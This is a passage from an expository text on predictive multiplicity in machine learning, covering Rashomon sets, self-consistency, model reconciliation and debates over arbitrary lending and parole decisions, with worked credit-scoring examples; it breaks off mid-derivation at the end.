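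Some cases lie between variance and multiplicity. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies competing models that arise because the recorded outcomes are themselves partly random. Suppose a lender's records include 100 people with the rejected applicant's features, each with a 55% chance of default, and its model predicts whatever most of them did. If their outcomes were drawn again, there would be about a 13% chance that fewer than half would default and the model would accept her. With 1,000 such borrowers, the chance drops below 0.1%. The data could have come out differently, as in a study of variance, but the question is which other models would have been just as defensible given what the lender could know, as in a study of multiplicity.

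### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues wanted a measure of how arbitrary a person's prediction is that ignores both accuracy and the costs of mistakes. They define *self-consistency* as the chance that two models from the same training procedure, trained on different samples, give a person the same prediction. It is therefore one minus the disagreement rate. If B bootstrap models include B₀ that predict 0 and B₁ that predict 1, the estimate is

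self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

For the applicant whom 62 of 100 models reject, this is 1 − (2 × 62 × 38)/(100 × 99) = 0.52. The value is 1 when all the models agree about a person and about 0.5 when they split evenly. In their random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test data had a value below 0.7, meaning the models split more evenly than about 82 to 18.

Cooper and colleagues chose this measure over two existing ones. Their own definition of variance, the average loss between the predictions of two models, depends on the size of the costs. If wrongly rejecting a borrower costs 1 unit and lending to a defaulter costs 4, the applicant's variance is 1.19. Doubling both costs doubles the variance to 2.38 but leaves the threshold and every decision unchanged. Domingos's variance measures departures from the main prediction. They consider the main prediction unreliable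 when the models are nearly evenly split, because one more bootstrap model could reverse it. With unequal costs, it can even be the prediction that the minority of models make.

Self-consistency measures how stable a procedure is, not whether its predictions are right, so a procedure that always makes the same mistake is perfectly self-consistent.

Cooper and colleagues place no accuracy condition on the models they count, which they see as a difference from work on multiplicity. In their view, that work usually aims to pick one model from the Rashomon set by some other criterion, which moves the arbitrariness into model selection. If 100 good models split evenly on a person's prediction, choosing one settles the prediction but adds no evidence for it. Cooper and colleagues prefer to keep the whole ensemble and abstain when self-consistency is low, and they use the same approach to study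 gaps between groups. Their objection is strongest when the criterion has nothing to do with the person's case. A lender that chose a model because rejected applicants could more easily improve their chances under it could at least give them that reason, but it would not be evidence that they are more likely to default.

Self-consistency can also be measured on a Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo apply it to any finite set of competing models and derive its lowest possible average for a given average error rate. Suppose ten models each err on 20% of people. Average self-consistency is lowest when exactly two models are wrong about each person. Cooper and colleagues' formula then gives 1 − (2 × 2 × 8)/(10 × 9) ≈ 0.64. If all ten models err on the same people, self-consistency is 1. The average can fall between these two values with the same 20% error rate, so a lender has to compare the models'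 predictions person by person to find it.

### Different seeds, different Rashomon sets

Theory leaves open how much the accuracy filter matters for the models people train in practice. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026) tested this for three sources of randomness in neural network training: the initial weights, the order of the training records, and *dropout*, which switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting.

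The researchers trained pools of 100 networks. Within a pool, they varied one ingredient and held the other two fixed, or varied all three together. They repeated this for four batch sizes (the number of records processed at once in training) and five datasets. Three datasets were tables of measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms, and two were image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each pool and each of ten values of ε from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, they kept the networks whose test accuracy was within ε of the pool's best and computed the ambiguity of those networks.

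On the tabular data, varying only the initial weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets and the highest ambiguity. Varying the order or the dropout gave larger sets whose members agreed more. When all three varied, the results were close to those from varying only the initial weights.

A training procedure whose accuracy varies more has a smaller Rashomon set partly because its best model is further above the average, so fewer models come within the tolerance. For the spoken letters with the smallest batch size, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across initial weights and 0.9 across dropout seeds. If accuracies were normally distributed, the best of 100 networks would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 4 points for initial weights and 2.3 for dropout. With a tolerance of 3 points, roughly a quarter of the networks would qualify when the initial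 weights vary, and roughly 80% when the dropout varies. The networks that qualify can still differ greatly in their individual predictions, because the tolerance applies only to their total number of errors.

On the image data, the differences between the three ingredients were much smaller. On Fashion-MNIST the results almost coincided, with ambiguity usually below 20%. This is closer to what *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found for image networks without any accuracy filter. There, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data, or the random alterations of the training images produced as much variance as varying all three. In short training runs, even a slight change to a single initial weight led two networks to disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. If any one source of randomness can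 produce the full variance, a developer who fixes two of the seeds and lets the third vary gains no stability.

The 2026 study used a simple network for all the tables and a deeper one for all the images, so it can't show whether the contrast between tables and images comes from the data or the networks. Each dataset also had only one fixed training set. The pools therefore measure the effect of the seed after an accuracy filter, and the results don't include variance from drawing a different sample, which is the only kind in Ganesh and colleagues' formula.

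## How multiplicity differs from uncertainty

Ganesh and colleagues separate multiplicity from uncertainty, as they separate it from variance, by changing which models count. Their formula for uncertainty averages a person's scores over the whole hypothesis class, weighting each model by its *posterior*, which is its probability given the data. For multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues keep the formula but drop every model outside the Rashomon set:

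- uncertainty = H(average score over all models, weighted by posterior)
- multiplicity = H(average score over the models in R(ε), with their posteriors rescaled to add up to 1)

H is the entropy. They call the second line a temporary definition, adopted for the comparison. A few small cases show what it measures.

### Testing the entropy measure

Suppose every good model gives an applicant a score of 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the measure is at its maximum of 1 bit, although no two models disagree. The measure is also 1 bit if half of the good models give 0.9 and half give 0.1, because the average is still 0.5. Only the mutual information distinguishes the two cases, as the earlier table of scores showed.

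The measure can also rise when the accuracy filter removes the only disagreement. Suppose the data leave two plausible models. The first has a posterior of 0.6 and gives the applicant a probability of 0.5. The second has a posterior of 0.4 and gives her 0.9, but its accuracy falls just outside the tolerance. The average over both models is 0.66, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The Rashomon set contains only the first model, so the measure reports 1 bit of multiplicity even though the set contains no disagreement.

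The measure errs in the other direction in the earlier case, where the outcome always equals feature A and feature B matches A for 98% of people. Among 10,000 records the two features differ about 200 times, and A is right every time, so the model that uses B has a posterior probability of zero. The measure and the mutual information are then both 0 bits for everyone. But with a tolerance of three percentage points, the model that uses B is in the Rashomon set, and it disagrees with the model that uses A on about one person in fifty. Ambiguity and discrepancy are above zero here because they don't depend on the posterior.

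The formula works better when models output only yes or no, because each model's own entropy is then zero and all the entropy comes from disagreement. A 62 to 38 split among equally weighted models gives 0.96 bits.

### Noise without multiplicity, and the reverse

The two-feature case has no noise. In the opposite case, 60% of a group defaults and every good model gives each person in it a score of 0.6. All the models reject the whole group, although 40 of every 100 people would have repaid. Ganesh and colleagues say that comparing more models adds little in such cases, and that a measure of uncertainty is enough.

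The table adds two more cases. In one, features A and B happened to match in all 50 training records, so the data can't show which one matters. The other is the small group described earlier, whose members all get a score of 0.2 although only 10% of them default.

| Case | Noise | Epistemic uncertainty | Multiplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every good model says 0.6, and 60% default | 0.97 bits | none | none |
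| y equals A; 10,000 records, in which B often differs from A | none | none | for 2% of people |
| y equals A; 50 records, in which B never differs from A | none | 1 bit, for the people whose A and B differ | for 2% of people |
| Every model says 0.2, and 10% default | 0.47 bits | yes, but the models' scores don't reveal it | none |

The second and third rows differ only in the number of records. The extra records remove the epistemic uncertainty but don't change the multiplicity, because the tolerance is the same.

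### A fair coin

Suppose every borrower has a 50% chance of defaulting. Any yes-or-no model is then wrong half the time, whether it predicts default for everyone, for no one, or for only some borrowers. All such models are equally accurate, so ambiguity is 100% even with ε = 0.

If the models instead output a score s and are judged by squared loss, the expected loss is 0.25 + (s − 0.5)². This is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.5 at s = 0 or s = 1, so 0.5 is the single best score. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) states the general fact that the true probabilities have the lowest expected squared error of all models, whatever p is. Whether the coin produces multiplicity therefore depends on whether the model must output a label or may output a probability.

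Even when one score is best, good models can disagree on the decision because their scores can fall on either side of a threshold of 0.5. The probability at which the two decisions tie also depends on the costs. With the lender's earlier threshold of 0.2, all sensible models reject the coin-toss applicant, and the tie is at p = 0.2, where the entropy is only 0.72 bits. Decisions are easiest to reverse where p equals the threshold, and noise may be far from its maximum there.

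Roth and colleagues also warn about calling 0.5 the *true* probability. Suppose a forecaster knows only the date. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's probability was always 0 or 1. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of past rain. But if a second forecaster's predictions had a lower squared error on new days, the first would have to admit that 0.5 was wrong.

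### How noise makes room for good models

Noise is different from multiplicity but can cause it. Reversing a yes-or-no prediction for people whose probability of a "yes" outcome is p changes their error rate by |2p − 1|, which shrinks as p approaches one half. The table assumes that everyone is equally predictable and that ε is one percentage point of error.

| Chance that the best prediction is right | Best possible error rate | Extra error per reversed prediction | Most people that one good model can reverse |
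| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.505 | 49.5% | 0.01 | 100% |

With squared loss the effect disappears because, as in the coin example, noise adds the same amount to every model's expected loss and cancels when one compares a model with the best one. A tolerance of 0.01 admits any score within 0.1 of p, whether p is 0.5 or 0.9. Noise matters only indirectly, by making averages from a finite sample less reliable. A lender that ties its tolerance to sampling error therefore accepts more models when outcomes are noisier.

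Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, treat odd labels as one cause of disagreement among good models. They call a record an outlier if its outcome contradicts a confident average prediction of those models. They flip the outcomes of outliers in the training data and can then retrain the models. In their tests, this step alone did not consistently reduce disagreement.

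The step is also risky when the outliers are ordinary noise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with the same features default, and the models correctly score all 1,000 at 0.1. If the cut-off for a confident prediction is 0.15, the 100 defaults count as outliers. Flipping their labels leaves a group with no recorded defaults, which retrained models would score near 0. The retrained models might well agree more, but their scores would all be too low.

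### When the tolerance works as a confidence interval

A Rashomon set can describe epistemic uncertainty if the tolerance depends on the data in the right way. Take the lender who predicts one number, the years that borrowers need to repay. The outcomes have a variance of σ² = 4, and the good constants are those within √ε of the sample average ȳ. If the lender sets

ε = 3.84σ²/n,

the interval becomes ȳ ± 1.96σ/√n, since 3.84 is 1.96 squared. That is the textbook 95% confidence interval for the mean.

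| Loans | ε = 3.84σ²/n | Good constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.84 | ȳ ± 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.154 | ȳ ± 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | ȳ ± 0.04 |

The earlier example used a fixed ε of 0.04, which gives the set ȳ ± 0.2 at every sample size. This set matches the 95% interval only at 384 loans. With fewer loans, it leaves out constants that the data can't rule out. With 10,000 loans, it consists mostly of constants that the data nearly rule out.

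*Relative likelihood* extends the idea to models with many features. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the outcomes that occurred, and its relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood in the class. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) keep every model whose relative likelihood is at least α, and describe the resulting set as analogous to a confidence region. The scores that these models give a person form her credal set.

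This is a Rashomon set under another name. If loss is the average logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood divided by n, then a relative likelihood of at least α means exactly that the loss is within

ε = ln(1/α)/n

of the best. For the repayment example with normal outcomes, the 95% interval corresponds to α ≈ 0.15.

Löhr and colleagues illustrate the choice of α with ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which came up heads. The lending equivalent is ten similar borrowers with a true default rate of 0.5, six of whom defaulted. The best-fitting probability is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true rate, and every probability in it would lead a lender with a threshold of 0.5 to reject the applicant. With α = 0.15, the set runs from about 0.30 to 0.85, which leaves the decision open because it includes probabilities on both sides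 of the threshold.

Löhr and colleagues judge credal sets by coverage (how often the set contains the true probabilities) and efficiency (how narrow it is). Lowering α improves coverage but widens the sets. Nobody can list every neural network whose relative likelihood is at least α, and ordinary ensembles cluster around the best-fitting model. Löhr and colleagues therefore stop training each network at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. They also initialize each network to predict a different class with near-certainty, so that the ensemble's predictions start as far apart as possible and move closer together during training.

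A tolerance chosen for business convenience can't be interpreted this way. Suppose a lender with 8,000 records accepts any model whose logarithmic loss is within 0.01 of the best, because the difference wouldn't noticeably affect its profits. That corresponds to α = e⁻⁸⁰, so the set includes models under which the lender's records are more than 10³⁴ times less probable than under the best model. Disagreement within the set shows how much freedom the lender has to choose a model, but very little about how much the lender doesn't know.

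The factor 3.84 also applies only to models with one adjustable parameter. For a model with ten, the usual large-sample theory gives 18.3. No simple value exists for neural networks, so for them α is better understood as an adjustable setting than as a confidence level.

### Two models that often disagree can't both be right

Roth and colleagues argue that when two models disagree about probabilities, the disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the models' scores differ by more than δ for a large share of people. Among those people, consider the group that model 1 scores higher. Model 1's average score for this group exceeds model 2's by more than δ, but the group has only one default rate, so at least one of the averages is wrong by more than δ/2. The default rate of a large group can be measured, even though one person's risk cannot.

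Their algorithm, Reconcile, uses this to correct the models. It can be tested on the two calibrated models from the section on uncertainty. Model A used only debt, and model B used only time in the job. For 100 of the 400 borrowers, A predicted 0.6 and B predicted 0.4. For another 100, the predictions were reversed. Half of each group defaulted. Let δ = 0.05, and let w = 5% be the share of people about whom the models may still disagree at the end.

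1. Find everybody whose two scores differ by more than δ. Here that is 200 of the 400.
2. Split them into those with the higher score from A and those with the higher score from B.
3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the actual default rate. Both models are off by 0.1 in both groups.
4. Pick the model and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of the population times the squared gap, and shift that model's scores for the group by the gap. The errors tie here, so suppose A's 0.6 becomes 0.5.
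5. Repeat until the scores differ by more than δ for less than a share w of people.

After four corrections, both models give 0.5 to both groups, and the squared error of each has fallen from 0.24 to 0.235. Every correction lowers one model's squared error by at least wδ²/16, even with the rounding the proof requires, so the process must stop.

The two models now agree, but Roth and colleagues state explicitly that the models need not be correct. Both still give 0.6 to the borrowers with high debt and a short time in the job, of whom 70% default. The models never disagreed about those people, so the algorithm did not correct their scores. The 200 people on whom the models now agree have a score exactly at the threshold, where a tiny difference still reverses the decision. Du, Ngo and Wu have since extended the method so that the models also agree on the best decision.

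Roth and colleagues say researchers keep finding multiplicity, even if equally good models can always correct each other, because hypothesis classes are restricted. Two linear models can tie for best among linear models and still disagree, but their corrected versions may not be linear. In the example, the corrected A depends on time in the job because the groups being corrected depend on B's scores. A lender therefore needs B or B's data to apply the correction to new applicants.

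Averaging the two models is a simpler way to use their disagreement. By the identity that Eaton and colleagues use, the average of A and B has a squared error of 0.235, which matches Reconcile without using any outcome data. Averaging does worse than Reconcile when one model is right. Suppose 90% of a group default, A predicts 0.9 and B predicts 0.1. The average is 0.5, while Reconcile leaves A alone and moves B to 0.9. The identity also explains why disagreement in scores shrinks among large, well-trained models. The average of two networks of a given size is a network of twice that size. If doubling the size would barely reduce the error, two nearly optimal networks can't disagree much.

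Reconcile has other limits:

- It needs fresh records that trained neither model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number grows as 1/(w³δ²), however complex the models are, compared with 1/(wδ²) for measuring the default rate of one group of share w. At w = 5% that is 400 times as many.
- It bounds how often two models disagree, and ambiguity can survive that. In the earlier set of 100 models that each err on a different person, any two disagree about 2% of people. With w = 5%, Reconcile would change nothing, and ambiguity would stay at 100%.
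- Some people remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could send these few cases to a panel of experts or use the more favourable of the two predictions.

They also consider what happens when more models arrive after the first two. Collecting fresh data for every comparison would be expensive, so they attach a single held-out dataset to a model. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group, and the model is changed if the group is large enough and the model's average score for it is clearly wrong. Techniques for safely reusing held-out data allow the number of challenges to grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

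### Tests of reconciliation

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the first implementation on five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. They built pairs of models that had similar squared errors but whose scores differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. The models in each pair were of different types, or had trained on separate records or features.

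Reconcile finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, while the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800 rounds. The remaining disagreement was nearly always zero, and accuracy improved. However, two models counted as similar even if their squared errors differed by as much as 0.05, so in some pairs the algorithm may simply have been correcting the weaker model.

Behzad and colleagues also merged whole sets of models by reconciling them one after another. The merged model had a lower squared error than a majority vote or a randomly chosen model, but plain averaging did better on the one regression task. The result also depended on the order of merging, so the procedure replaces an arbitrary choice of model with an arbitrary choice of order. On census income data, the final squared error was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another. On COMPAS, ambiguity after reconciliation could differ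 by more than 0.1 between orders.

When a bad model is reconciled with a good one, its squared error afterwards provably exceeds the good model's original error by at most 4δ + 3w. At the settings used in the experiments, this margin is 0.95, which makes the guarantee uninformative because a model that predicts 0.5 for everybody has a squared error of only 0.25. The merged model still performed well in tests that replaced most of the models in the set with random predictors.

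Haghighat and colleagues changed the method in three ways. They start with the pairs that disagree most, accept a correction only if it lowers the error on held-out data, and move the worse model towards both the outcomes and the average of all the models. When they applied this to the best 25 models on each of four datasets, the share of people on whom two models' scores differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to 99.8%, while accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% relative to simple averaging. Some of that agreement follows from the design, because pulling models towards their average makes them agree whether or not the average is right.

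They conclude that reconciliation doesn't correct a bias that all the models share, as the example with A and B also shows. Their evidence is that the average gap between a person's score and the outcomes of the 30 most similar held-out cases fell by only 1% to 5%. This measure is a poor test of bias when outcomes are noisy. If 30% of a group default, the correct score of 0.3 has an average gap of 0.42, while a score of 0 has a gap of 0.3. Overconfident scores can therefore have smaller gaps than correct ones, which may be why majority voting, whose vote shares tend towards 0 and 1, reduced the gap most.

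### Do uncertainty-aware models disagree less?

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) tested whether models built to estimate their own uncertainty are also more stable. Using census income, credit and mortgage data, they compared ordinary neural networks with networks whose last layer is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions are less certain for cases unlike the training data.

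| Data | Ambiguity, ordinary network | Ambiguity, uncertainty-aware network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Credit | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| Mortgages | 0.021 | 0.14 |

The uncertainty-aware networks disagreed with one another more than the ordinary networks did on all three datasets, although overall performance was nearly the same. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that small changes in training push the uncertainty-aware networks' scores across the threshold more easily. Mortgages had the least ambiguity with ordinary networks and the most with uncertainty-aware ones, so the amount of multiplicity depends on the combination of data and model type.

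The uncertainty estimates were still useful for finding unstable cases. The researchers computed uncertainty as s(1 − s) from each score s. For the uncertainty-aware networks, people with high values were on average more likely to get a different prediction from another good model, or from a model retrained after a small change in the data. For ordinary networks, this relationship varied by dataset. The uncertainty-aware networks' scores also predicted poorly which people the ordinary networks would disagree about, so a lender would have to measure uncertainty and instability on the same kind of model.

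## Is a decision arbitrary if an equally good model would reverse it?

A lender's model rejects an applicant, and she learns that another model, equally accurate, would have accepted her. Lenders usually justify a model by its accuracy, but accuracy gives no reason to use this model instead of the other. Black and colleagues build their argument on this gap. It has two premises and a conclusion:

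1. An equally accurate model would have accepted her.
2. The lender has no other reason to prefer the model that rejected her.
3. Therefore, the lender cannot justify her rejection.

Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took such differences as a sign of arbitrary assessment. Black and colleagues reply that if the bureaus have similar information and similar aims, much of the difference probably comes from them using different but equally good models.

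### When everybody has a reversing model

Black and colleagues note that, in theory, some equally accurate model would reverse any given person's prediction. This holds in the earlier example, where the class contains every function of the features, because changing one person's prediction adds at most one error. Among 10,000 people with distinct features, that lowers accuracy by at most 0.0001, so each person has a model within that tolerance that reverses their prediction.

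Requiring the other model to be exactly as accurate doesn't rule out a reversal. If the lender's model was right about the applicant, changing her prediction and correcting one of the model's mistakes about somebody else leaves the number of errors the same.

This argument applies too widely. It holds for an applicant with a 55% chance of default and for one with a 99% chance, and it gives every accepted applicant an equally accurate model that would have rejected her. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) prove in *Cross-model Fairness* that, with a class of models this flexible, everybody gets the favourable outcome if a decision-maker gives each person the best outcome that any equally accurate model offers. A lender following this rule would accept every applicant, including all those who would default.

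The premise therefore needs a restricted class of models. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a rule that copies the outcome of the single most similar past case, which a developer can steer to almost any prediction by manipulating the training data. Requiring the rule to use at least 42 cases removes much of that freedom. A lender could also require that a better credit record never leads to a worse decision. Suppose 200 other rejected applicants have records at least as good as hers, and 120 of them would default. Under this requirement, a model that accepts her must accept all 200, adding 120 errors and removing 80. Unless other changes offset some of the 40 extra errors, the model would fall well outside a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points.

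Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, include a similar restriction in their account of when people can contest a decision. They treat conflicting predictions as grounds for overturning a decision when the models are equally well supported by theory and by evidence. A model that makes an exception of one applicant for no reason fits the data but has no theoretical support.

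The alternative is to count how many models accept the applicant. Her complaint is much stronger if 38 of 100 models from an ordinary training procedure accept her than if only one does. Sokol and colleagues compare the models to jurors and concede that one favourable vote against an overwhelming majority is a difficult case. The count depends on how the lender samples the models, and choosing a cut-off, such as 10%, means deciding how much doubt should protect her.

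If a loan officer makes the final decision, a different score may not change it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that studies of multiplicity generally don't test this. Its randomised experiment in college admissions can be used to measure how often a different model would change the decision, and not just the score.

### Reasons other than accuracy

The lender may have had a good reason not to use a sensible model that would have accepted the applicant. The model it chose may be simple enough for staff to check, have smaller gaps between groups, or rely on features that applicants can change. Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down such requirements in advance as a *meta-rule*. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The developer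 should also record the limits on its search, such as time and money, so that an outsider can judge whether it searched thoroughly enough.

A meta-rule can defeat the argument for some applicants, because a model that breaks the rule no longer counts as equally good, but it rarely settles every case. Suppose 62 of 100 equally accurate models reject the applicant, and the lender's meta-rule leaves 20 models, of which 12 reject her. The rule is a reason to ignore the other 80 models, but not to pick one of the 12 over one of the 8 that accept her. Black and colleagues therefore want the lender to choose and defend a method for combining the remaining 20.

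These reasons are also about the model and give no evidence about the applicant, which is Cooper and colleagues' objection to choosing from a Rashomon set. Whether that matters depends on what the lender owes the applicant. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black and colleagues discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative. On this view, someone rejected because the lender switched to a model with smaller gaps between groups has not lost anything she was entitled to. Black and colleagues reply that the same reasoning helps rejected applicants, since accuracy doesn't require a particular prediction for anyone either.

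US credit law is similarly cautious. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to explain a rejection, but lenders have to justify how they make decisions only when their method disadvantages a protected group. Black and colleagues see the duty to explain as an indirect check on arbitrary methods, because a strange explanation invites questions.

### Does an arbitrary choice wrong the applicant?

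Even if the lender has no justification, it may not have wronged anyone. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that "arbitrary" here most plausibly means that the lender's tool serves the lender's own aims less well than another tool would. Using such a tool is inefficient, but they see no general duty to others to pursue one's own aims efficiently. A lender does wrong an applicant if it breaks a promise about its criteria or rejects her because of her race, but the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination. On this definition, a choice between two equally accurate models is hardly arbitrary, since the lender loses nothing by it.

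Creel and Hellman's view changes when many companies use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. Suppose 62% of good models reject the applicant and she applies to ten lenders. If each lender draws its own model at random from that set, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%. If they all use the same model, the chance is 62%. Each lender is equally likely to reject her in both cases, but sharing a model makes it far more likely that she can't borrow anywhere. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary algorithm can't provide. They want to make the algorithms less uniform across companies rather than make each decision less arbitrary.

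Black and colleagues object that credit law protects applicants against arbitrary treatment even when they could go to another lender. Creel and Hellman think duties to explain decisions serve other purposes, such as exposing illegal reasons and letting people correct false records.

Sokol and colleagues argue that the harm lies in the choice of model itself. If a developer picks one of several equally accurate models ad hoc, a person whom another of those models would have treated better can object, no matter how many other lenders there are. They appeal to the presumption of innocence and to the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By their definition, a model is *cross-model fair* to a person only if every equally accurate model in its family gives her the same prediction. A model's fairness can therefore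 depend on models that the developer doesn't know about.

They tested this on models that other researchers had uploaded to a public repository for two credit datasets and one census income dataset. Within groups of equally accurate models, ambiguity was low for the most accurate groups but peaked at between 40% and 90% for less accurate ones. Giving each person the best available outcome usually lowered accuracy, by up to 15%. But in one of the credit datasets, 70% of people belonged to the favourable class, so models that were right less than 70% of the time became more accurate when everyone whose outcome was ambiguous received the favourable one.

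Creel and Hellman write mainly about private employers and lenders, while Sokol and colleagues find their strongest case in criminal justice, where the state has to justify a punishment. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Creel and Hellman accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. Medicine may be such a case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* questions whether patients can meaningfully consent to a diagnosis whose rationale varies between equally valid models. But the principle of giving the favourable outcome is hard to apply in medicine, because a patient with a suspicious scan may be worse off with false reassurance than with an unnecessary biopsy.

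### What the people affected prefer

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, studied how multiplicity affects laypeople's judgements of fairness. They explained multiplicity to US crowdworkers, then assigned each person one of eight scenarios, such as tumour detection, tax audits or airline upgrades. Participants rated a model's fairness, learned that an equally good model disagreed with it in some cases, and rated it again. The researchers analysed 358 responses.

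Learning about multiplicity did not change the average rating. However, answers about whether the model would make good and fair decisions fell slightly, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while answers about whether using it was appropriate rose slightly, by 0.13.

Participants had much stronger views on what to do when two models disagree. Asked to choose between pairs of options, they picked a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random choice in 27.9% of the pairs that included that. They also disliked ignoring the disagreement and using the original model, though they usually preferred this to a random choice. Meyer and colleagues point out that using the original model and choosing at random are mathematically the same for someone who faces the model once and knows nothing about it.

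The survey can't show whether multiplicity wrongs people. The scenarios were hypothetical, and no participant learned that models disagreed about the participant's own case. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings. The preference for human experts may also reflect a general distrust of algorithms, and the survey did not ask participants how often two experts would disagree.

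### Three complaints and their remedies

A rejected applicant who says "an equally good model would have accepted me" is complaining about multiplicity. The applicant might also have two other complaints, each of which calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

An applicant who says "Nobody could have predicted my outcome" is complaining about noise. Suppose 55% of people with her features default, but she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call her rejection normatively incorrect, because it is wrong about her, but epistemically correct, because it is what her features warrant. Every good model might reject her, so comparing models won't help. She needs information that the model did not use, such as a signed job contract. The lender can respond by declining to predict and asking for more evidence.

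Cooper and colleagues abstain when models disagree, which doesn't catch cases like this one. Noise and disagreement often occur together, though. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that, on medical images, models agreed more on the cases they were more likely to get right. The lender must also decide what happens after an abstention because, as Meyer and colleagues note, declining to decide about a loan often means refusing it.

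The complaint "your procedure is unstable" is about variance, and averaging addresses it. Suppose 62% of the models that a procedure produces on fresh samples reject an applicant. A single training run then has a 38% chance of accepting her, while a majority vote of 101 such models has less than a 1% chance. Averaging helps less if the lender has only one file of loans and uses bootstrap samples, because the vote can still change with a different file. Voting also doesn't resolve the complaint about multiplicity, because the 38% of models that accept her still exist. Meyer and colleagues warn that an ensemble can hide these models and make a decision harder to challenge.

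Choosing a model by lottery makes the choice deliberate, which addresses part of the complaint about multiplicity, but it can't establish that the applicant deserved rejection. Black and colleagues recommend the majority vote for government agencies, which have a special duty to be consistent. They suggest that private lenders could each draw one model at random and use it for everybody, so that lenders don't all reject the same applicants. For frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show, they suggest drawing a new model for every prediction.

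The *benefit of the doubt* gives an applicant the favourable outcome if any good model does. It fully answers the complaint about multiplicity, but the number of wrong decisions it leads to depends on how predictable the outcome is. The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions for 100 applicants, each predicted to default by 62% of the models.

| Method | Wrong decisions if 55% would default | Wrong decisions if 80% would default |
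| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote (rejects all 100) | 45 | 20 |
| Lottery among the models (rejects about 62) | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Benefit of the doubt (accepts all 100) | 55 | 80 |

Giving applicants the benefit of the doubt adds ten errors in 100 when the outcome is close to a coin toss, and 60 when 80% would default. The models are split the same way in both columns, so a lender that knows only the split can't tell how many errors leniency would add.

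The policy also wrongly clears more people as the number of models grows. Suppose each model has a 3% chance of clearing a person who will reoffend. If 78 models err independently, 91% of such people will be cleared by at least one model. The policy is workable only if the models mostly make the same mistakes.

### RisCanvi: the lowest risk in the pool

Singh and Castillo tested the benefit of the doubt with a pool of 78 models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. It uses 43 features, including criminal history, education and family support, to estimate whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Prison staff consider the result when they assess inmates, and judges consider those assessments when they decide on parole.

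Returning to prison doesn't always count as reoffending, because a person may return for a crime committed before the earlier sentence. To label outcomes reliably, the team worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a program, and checked its labels against known ones. The resulting data covered 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 39% of which led to reoffending. The team trained on 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 and on 1,958 people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended, and tested on 1,881 releases in 2019. They left out the other people released from 2015 to 2018, because nobody could have known before 2019 that they would stay out of prison for five years.

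The search for models had two stages:

1. An optimisation program looked for accurate scoring systems with whole-number weights, in which a worse value on a feature can never lower the risk. The researchers ran it with ten seeds, for four hours each.
2. Starting from each result, a second program searched among models with nearly the same loss for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups.

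With a tolerance of one percentage point, this gave them the 78 models. Both programs stopped before proving that they had found the best model, so the pool is a sample of the Rashomon set.

Singh and Castillo compared this pool with their lower bound on average self-consistency, which a set of K models reaches when its errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If r of the models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about her. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the part of μ after the decimal point. The bound is then

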